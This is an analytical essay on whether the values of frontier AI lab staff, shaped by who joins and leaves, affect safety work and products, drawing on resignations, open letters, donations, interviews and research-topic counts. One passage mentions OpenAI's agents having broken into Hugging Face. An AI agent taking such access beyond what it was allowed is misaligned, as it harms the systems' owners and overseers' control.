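The evidence supports the attraction step better. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought AI development under Sam Altman had become reckless, and they are a good example of founders whose goals determine who applies next. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, as Fortune (2024) reported. His move slightly lowered the average level of concern about safety among OpenAI's staff and slightly raised it among Anthropic's, without changing the average across the industry.

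Many engineers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, called this a one-sided talent war, citing data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some of them surely went for the mission, but Anthropic was also growing quickly, and people like to join a company whose shares are about to be worth a lot more.

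David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for a moratorium on AI, told Salon (2026) that Anthropic wants people to see it as "the good guys" and that this is part of the appeal for many of its employees. Krueger is a critic and meant this partly as a comment on marketing. But the reputation has the same effect on who joins whether or not it is deserved, because a worried graduate only has to believe it.

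Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced AI at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This goes against the simple attrition story. If worried people kept leaving faster, the longest-serving staff should be the least worried, as they are at Lab A. Perhaps worried people at Anthropic don't leave faster, or perhaps they do, but the early recruits were so worried to begin with that those who stayed are still more worried than last year's intake. Senior people may also know more about what is coming. Marks's remark is one insider's impression, and there is no published survey to check it against.

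### Evaporative cooling

Even a few departures may matter if the people who go are the ones who would have objected. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, asked why cults often come back stronger after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that people who have given away their property for a belief can't bear to think they were wrong. Yudkowsky suggested another reason, which is that the members with the most doubts leave first. When the fastest atoms escape from a gas, those left behind are cooler on average, although no single atom has slowed down. In the same way, a cult that loses its doubters becomes more fervent on average, and the doubters are no longer there to restrain the rest.

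The people who leave an AI lab would be the most alarmed, but losing them would probably change the average level of worry very little. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people has 400 who are worried, and 20 of those would refuse an order or go to a journalist. If eight of the 20 resign, the worried share falls from 40 per cent to 39.5, too small a change for a survey to detect, but the lab has lost two fifths of the people who might have objected in a meeting.

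The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar point in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a state school declines, the parents who care most about it are the first to move their children to a private one. They are also the parents who would have complained most effectively, and without their complaints the school declines further.

After Coxon resigned, though, Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. So a resignation can also start an argument among those who remain, at least at a company where worrying about AI risk is normal.

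Neither Schneider's model nor Yudkowsky's quite covers Coxon's own account. He talked to many colleagues before leaving and found broad agreement about the danger, according to an interview with *Time* that The Bhutanese carried. He said they stayed because they felt the race was happening anyway, so the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. If that's accurate, people at the lab are about as worried as Coxon but disagree with him about how to respond.

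This may be the trait that frontier labs select for most strongly. Lab B's 45 worried recruits came from 300 worried graduates. Suppose that 100 of those graduates think it is wrong to build such systems at all, and the other 200 think that worried people ought to be among those building them. If 1 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second join, Lab B still gets 45 worried recruits, with 44 of them from the second group. A survey would correctly find that most of its recruits are worried about AI, but would miss that almost nobody there thinks the lab should stop.

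### Whether to stay

Yoshua Bengio addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that he had spent years playing down the risks of his own research because he loved it, which he called motivated reasoning. His central argument is that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the companies' reason for racing, that a rival or China would otherwise get there first, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such systems safely.

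Bengio's letter is partly a job advertisement for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, though that doesn't make him wrong. LawZero is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it lacks time and people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than he does and argues against joining a frontier lab even to do safety research. Its premise is that these labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that none of them is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment. On this view, a recruit who plans to work only on safety has misunderstood the labs' priorities and incentives.

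Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public, which is the best argument for staying. An outside alignment researcher can't study a model that the company hasn't released. Staff can also push back. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe one such case. Senior insiders' statements can also carry weight because of their position. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI also paused parts of its model development in the summer, but that was after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the pause may have been due more to the break-in than to staff pressure.

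Another argument against leaving is that the company will hire somebody less worried as a replacement. At Lab A, a worried person who leaves has about an 18 per cent chance of being replaced by another worried person, compared with 56 per cent at Lab B. So the argument is strongest at the labs where worried people are rarest, which is also where a worried person has the fewest allies.

Bengio's letter could have a larger effect on people who haven't applied yet. Suppose it cut the share of worried graduates who join Lab B from 15 per cent to 5. The lab would hire 15 of them instead of 45, along with the same 35 others, so its total recruits would fall from 80 to 50 and the worried share from 56 to 30 per cent. Whether that's a good result depends on whether you prefer a bigger lab with more worried people or a smaller one with fewer. Bengio clearly prefers the smaller one, since he wants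 the companies to slow down. Someone who thinks the companies will find the other 30 people elsewhere should prefer the bigger lab with more worried people.

### Signatures

In July 2026, more than a thousand current AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for tools to slow automated AI development and for the US government to support an international effort. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the count on July 28. A copy of the list from that day has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

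This shows that not all frontier lab staff are relaxed about AI. It is weaker evidence of disagreement inside the labs, because signing wasn't clearly an act of dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In its own statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI. The signers also asked only for the option of slowing down, which someone who thinks the current speed is fine could support.

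The comments some signers left are more varied than the text they signed. One OpenAI researcher described a deadly race that no company will leave on its own. An Anthropic employee from abroad wanted American leadership for the sake of the free world, and a Google scientist worried about technology that doesn't serve the public interest. Nearly a quarter of the signers, 267 people, stayed anonymous, so at least some of them seem to have expected trouble if their names appeared. Those who gave their names include recruiters and salespeople as well as AI builders.

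The counts don't measure what share of staff are worried. Google has well over 100,000 employees, most of whom don't work on AI, and nobody knows how many people at any company read the statement and chose not to sign it.

### Donations

Political donations show a sharper split, at least at OpenAI. Pho and Waldron (2026) examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They looked at donations to two congressional candidates who had championed state AI safety laws, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco.

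| Employees' direct donations | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Bores | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people | no figure |
| To Wiener | about $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people | about $19,000 from 4 people |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was on the other side. He and his wife gave a combined $50 million to a pro-Trump committee and to Leading the Future, a network whose funders oppose AI regulation and which spent $6 million against Bores. No employee gave nearly as much. At Anthropic, Amodei gave $1 million to a committee that backs candidates who favour AI guardrails, and five of his staff gave it another $2.2 million between them.

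OpenAI's president and some of its staff visibly disagree, which is the opposite of what Schneider's model predicts. Anthropic looks much more like the model, with its chief executive and donors on the same side. But the donors are only 45 people at a company with thousands of employees, and they are an unusual group. By another count of the filings, in Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, the typical Anthropic donor had given $6,500 to campaigns by the end of March, while the average was over $12,500. The three biggest donors gave about a third of the total.

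Transformer also found that many of the largest donors at OpenAI seem to work on safety. It links the giving at both companies to effective altruism, the movement that much of the safety community comes from, and to LessWrong threads urging readers to support these candidates. The donations show that OpenAI employs some people who disagree with Brockman and can afford to donate. They don't show what other employees think, because someone who agrees with Brockman has little reason to give $3,500 to a cause that already has his millions.

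### Interviews

The journalist Jasmine Sun spoke off the record with researchers at frontier labs, for about an hour each, about their broad views on AI. She described the results in a June 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi.

Sun found that some researchers do the work because they are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, and others because they think the technology is coming whatever they do. Some want to secure their own future before AI leaves most people in a "permanent underclass" with nothing to sell. A few prominent people in the wider AI scene told her they didn't much mind whether humans or AI systems end up in charge. One was worried that "monkeys", his word for humans, were still in charge. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs.

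Their politics varied too, and included libertarians, leftists and people who don't care about politics. Yet when Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea, and that there wouldn't be many jobs left. They seem to share this forecast despite their other differences. One explanation may be that belief in rapid progress draws people to frontier labs, since someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has less reason to apply. Another may be that they have all seen the same models.

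Sun also thinks the word "doomer", which has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley for someone who wants to slow down, steers impressionable young people away from careful work and towards building. Technical safety research seems better protected, partly because people as eminent as Hinton have raised the alarm. In the invented example, the insult would lower the rate at which one kind of graduate joins by putting some of them off before they apply.

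Sun interviewed friends, acquaintances and strangers. People who agree to spend an hour with a journalist are probably more reflective than their colleagues, and perhaps more troubled. The signers and donors also selected themselves, which probably makes lab employees look more worried than they are. People who resign in public are the most strongly self-selected group. The four groups also overlap. Coxon and several of the large Anthropic donors are on the July list of signers.

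### What outsiders can't see

SignalFire's retention figures are about the best available from outside the labs. At the end of their second year, 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. These figures fit the invented example quite well, since people who leave at 10 per cent a year have an 81 per cent chance of lasting two years, and those who leave at 20 per cent have a 64 per cent chance. But SignalFire counted all staff together. OpenAI's 67 per cent could mean that its worried staff were leaving in large numbers, or that rivals were offering its engineers more money, and the two would have opposite effects on the staff who remain.

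Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers in December 2025, but it covered how they use AI in their own work. No frontier lab seems to have published a representative survey of its staff's views on AI risk, and none has released the numbers needed to apply the odds rule, which are how many people with each view applied, got an offer, accepted it and left.

People who leave may not be free to explain why. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report. The small number of public complaints before then therefore doesn't show that people were leaving happy.

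## How far do builders' own values decide what gets built and how much safety work is done?

Builders' values could affect AI in at least three ways. Researchers could choose topics they care about, staff could leave traces of their opinions in products, and a laboratory full of worried people could put more effort into safety. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a company might let its researchers study whatever they like and still release its next model on a date the chief executive picked.

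### Values in research papers

Machine learning researchers have rarely explained in print how their work would help anyone outside the field. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality presented as desirable. Of the 59 values they found, performance was the most common, appearing in 96 per cent of papers. Generalisation (working well on new data) appeared in 89 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Autonomy, justice and respect for persons appeared in none.

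Sixty-eight per cent of the papers mentioned no need in society that the work might meet. Another 17 per cent named a need without explaining how the work connected to it, and only 4 per cent made a rigorous case for the connection. One paper discussed possible harms, and another mentioned that there might be some.

The authors may still have cared. As Birhane and colleagues point out, researchers write conference papers to win over reviewers. Someone who took up medical imaging because her father died of cancer might still fill her paper with accuracy figures. The study is therefore better evidence of what the field rewards than of what its members value, although people who dislike those rewards may leave. Meanwhile, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19.

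The sample is small and ends just before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The closest thing to a replication is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), which used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Authors in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, as Birhane and colleagues had found.

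The agreement is reassuring, but Jiang and colleagues used keyword searches, a method that Birhane and colleagues had tried and rejected because such searches favour values that are easy to spot. The phrase "state-of-the-art accuracy" is easier to detect than a hint of worry about surveillance. Jiang and colleagues also looked only at abstracts, where authors have little room for either.

### The share of research on safety

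Safety has since become a much more common topic. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used an AI model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers were those about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). That year they outnumbered papers on AI ethics, such as discrimination and privacy, for the first time. In a separate count of ICLR and ICML, the two big machine learning conferences for which 2026 figures exist, safety's share this year was 8.3 per cent.

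The figure depends heavily on the definition. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords covering a much wider range of problems, including hate speech and factual errors. By their count, the share rose much less, from about 9 per cent in 2022 to about 12 per cent in 2025.

The share in Silva's narrower count jumped from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and the speed of that rise is a reason to doubt that researchers' values caused it. It came soon after ChatGPT made language models famous and gave researchers a new kind of system to study. The dedicated safety community can't account for most of the growth either. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences had a detectable link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. Some of the other authors surely worry about AI too, but many may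 have moved to a busy new topic.

The problems researchers choose also fit poorly with the idea that fear of catastrophe drives the field. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers Silva counted were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 were about deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks or the control of untrustworthy systems. Laboratories often publish work on these last topics as reports or blog posts, which Silva's count leaves out, but the gap between the two groups is still very large.

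Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five influences on which risks get attention, none of them a personal conviction: legal requirements, companies' commercial interests, how easy a harm is to identify, the hope of quick results, and industry's hold over academic research. They looked for papers on the mental effects of relying on AI, such as addiction or the loss of skills, and found 10 among about 18,000 in 2025. They acknowledge that their five explanations rest largely on their own impressions, and they didn't test them.

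Values may matter more for which kinds of harm people study. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics and classes only 9.5 per cent of them as a mixture of the two. Silva found that 78 per cent of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 per cent of safety abstracts, and that only eight safety abstracts mentioned race. Silva argues that the safety field leaves out harms to Black people because of whose lives its founders had in mind.

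Some of that gap comes from Silva's rules, which put most research on social bias under ethics, as the paper acknowledges. The two groups may also have chosen topics that suited their training, since a sociologist is better prepared to interview people harmed by an algorithm than to study a model's internal workings. Asking researchers why they chose their topics would help separate these explanations, but neither study did.

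### Traces in products

A chatbot's opinions come from many people, most of whom don't work for the company that makes it. The model learns from text written by strangers and from the preferences of paid raters, who are usually contractors. The company chooses the text, writes the raters' instructions and may add hidden instructions to every conversation. Governments also influence what chatbots say. Chinese rules, for example, require them to uphold "core socialist values". An engineer's politics could influence any of the company's choices, but so could a lawyer's caution or a marketing manager's guess about what customers want.

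Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models from companies in several parts of the world. They prompted each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as the whistleblower Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. This avoids asking models directly for their opinions, which produces answers that change with the wording of the question.

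American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave more favorable ratings to many leaders of China, North Korea and the Soviet Union. Among the American models, Google's Gemini rated people associated with inclusion and sustainability more highly, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, did the same for those associated with national sovereignty.

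The paper's title suggests that models reflect the views of the people who built them, but the results don't fit well with what we know about staff. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok more than Gemini, although most American technology workers lean left. The same model, built by the same staff, also gave different assessments in different languages. Company decisions and training text are more likely causes than staff views. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because companies publish too little about how they design their models. The models they tested are about two years old.

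*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a newer study also from Ghent University, compares models with ordinary people. It put 47 questions from the European Social Survey, on subjects such as trust, climate change and personal values, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. It asked each question 20 times and compared each model's most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries.

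The score for each question is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the number of options. On a five-point question, a model one step away from a person scores 0.8, and a model two steps away scores 0.6. Averages ranged from 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale, so its high score doesn't show that it shares Europeans' values. The middle answer to a five-point question is never more than two steps from anyone's, so a model with no opinions could score quite well by always choosing it.

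On average, the models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and further from those of religious people, especially Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The people most and least comfortable on their household income differed by about 0.04 in how close they were to the models, or a fifth of a step on a five-point question. Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the furthest, differed by 0.09. Some of the questions were about same-sex couples and gender equality, which may explain part of the distance from religious respondents.

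AI builders also tend to be well educated and well paid, so we would expect this pattern if they passed on their own values. But the pattern was broadly similar across American, French and Chinese companies, whose staff grew up in very different places. A shared source, such as overlapping training text, explains that similarity more easily. That explanation is still incomplete, because the models were relatively close both to people who spend the most time online, who probably write more of the text, and to people who spend the least.

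The European Social Survey could provide a more direct test. Be'ery and Epstein used earlier rounds of it to identify software developers. If models reflect their makers' values, the models' answers should be closer to those of developers than to those of equally educated and well-paid people in other jobs. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The test would still be imperfect, because Wightman and colleagues asked the models everything in English and as multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when someone asks for help with a real decision.

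### What engineers can do about their concerns

Conference papers also give little information about how much effort companies put into safety. Companies now produce more than 90 per cent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI, and they increasingly withhold details such as the size of their training data. No frontier lab seems to publish the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety.

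In July 2023, OpenAI committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. After Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. The team's members presumably cared about safety as much as anyone in the industry, but they didn't decide how the company allocated its computing power.

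Engineers outside AI safety have similar trouble. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, an opinion piece for software developers, Widder (2022) argued that engineers whose concerns went unanswered could leave, because they were in such demand that they could find another job with little or no loss of pay.

A year later, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging findings in *It's about power*. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 across five continents about their ethical concerns at work, including military uses. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Their own precarious circumstances held some back, and what their organisations rewarded held back others. Widder's opinion piece had ended with a link to a survey on this subject, probably the same one. If so, some respondents had read an article about ethics and were probably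 more willing than most engineers to act on their concerns.

Responsible AI practitioners interviewed by Rakova and colleagues (2021) described misaligned incentives and companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure. Widder (2024) adds in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that the usual methods of AI ethics give more weight to concerns expressed in numbers. For example, an engineer who can show that a system fails 8 per cent of the time will be taken seriously more easily than a colleague who thinks nobody should build it.

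Many developers carry on with work that troubles them. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers, apparently the same people whom Miklian and Hoelscher asked about democracy. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would ignore the problem when work put them in a compromising position.

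There is some evidence that a different workforce would notice more problems. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often and felt more able to act on them. But 28 per cent of the sample were Black women from the Global South and 29 per cent were white men from the Global North, so some of the difference could come from workplaces in, say, Nigeria and Germany rather than from the people themselves. Practitioners of all kinds often lacked support for dealing with the problems they saw.

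### Project Maven and the pledge that followed

In the best-known case of AI staff changing their employer's policy, Google employees learned in 2018 that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter asking the chief executive to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that broke international norms.

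It helped the staff that AI specialists were scarce, the press was interested, and the contract was so small relative to Google's revenue that the company would lose little money by giving in. Even so, they only changed what Google did. The project continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. Employees objected, and in April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the change. The company didn't restore the ban. Alex Turner's resignation over a military contract in July 2026 suggests that the protest had not got staff what they wanted.

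Most Google employees who donated to politicians were still giving to Democrats when the company dropped the ban, so a shift in staff politics probably didn't cause the change. The military market for AI had grown much larger, and years of lay-offs across the technology industry had given employees less reason to think they were indispensable.

### Whether hiring different people would help

If competition and management decide what a company builds, changing who it hires would make little difference. A lab could double its number of worried engineers and still release its next model on schedule, because its managers would fear that a rival might release a comparable one first. They could also replace any engineer who refused to help. This is the most serious objection to the idea that self-selection shapes AI. Google's reversal, OpenAI's broken promise on computing power and the experiences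 of Widder's engineers all support it, as does Jacob Coxon's account of colleagues who agreed with him about the danger and kept working.

These cases probably make staff look less influential than they are, because failures get more attention. An engineer who asks for another week of testing and gets it has no reason to resign, write an open letter or complain to a researcher.

When staff are scarce, employers can also find it harder to override their objections. Project Maven is evidence of this, as is the episode Lovely describes in which OpenAI's employees made its president back down. But this bargaining power is uneven. Losing a few of its best researchers could set a lab back by months, whereas new graduates are entering a weak market for junior programmers. If influence depends on bargaining power, the values of a few hundred senior people may count for more than those of everyone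 else who works on AI.

Ordinary staff also make many small decisions that no manager sees. Suppose engineers at a lab often choose whether to spend an afternoon on a safety test that nobody asked for. Engineers who worry about safety run it 60 per cent of the time, and the others 40 per cent. If the worried share of the staff rises from a fifth to a half, the lab runs the test 50 per cent of the time instead of 44. That could catch some serious faults over a year, but a management rule requiring the test would do far more.

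Nobody has measured how large this effect is in a real lab. The nearest evidence is Olson and colleagues' finding that some groups report more problems, but it concerns what people notice, not what they do next. A lab could measure the effect by counting the tests run and problems reported by similar teams with different shares of worried staff.

Even if managers decide how much safety work gets done, self-selection can still matter among the people who found and run AI companies. In Moreira and colleagues' comparison of the public with *Time*'s list of influential people in AI, the academics, younger people and non-billionaires on the list had views closer to the public's. Most developers in Miklian and Hoelscher's survey thought their founder's or chief executive's beliefs influenced the company's products.

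Anthropic is difficult for both sides to explain. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, but by Coxon's account their company is now locked in the same race.
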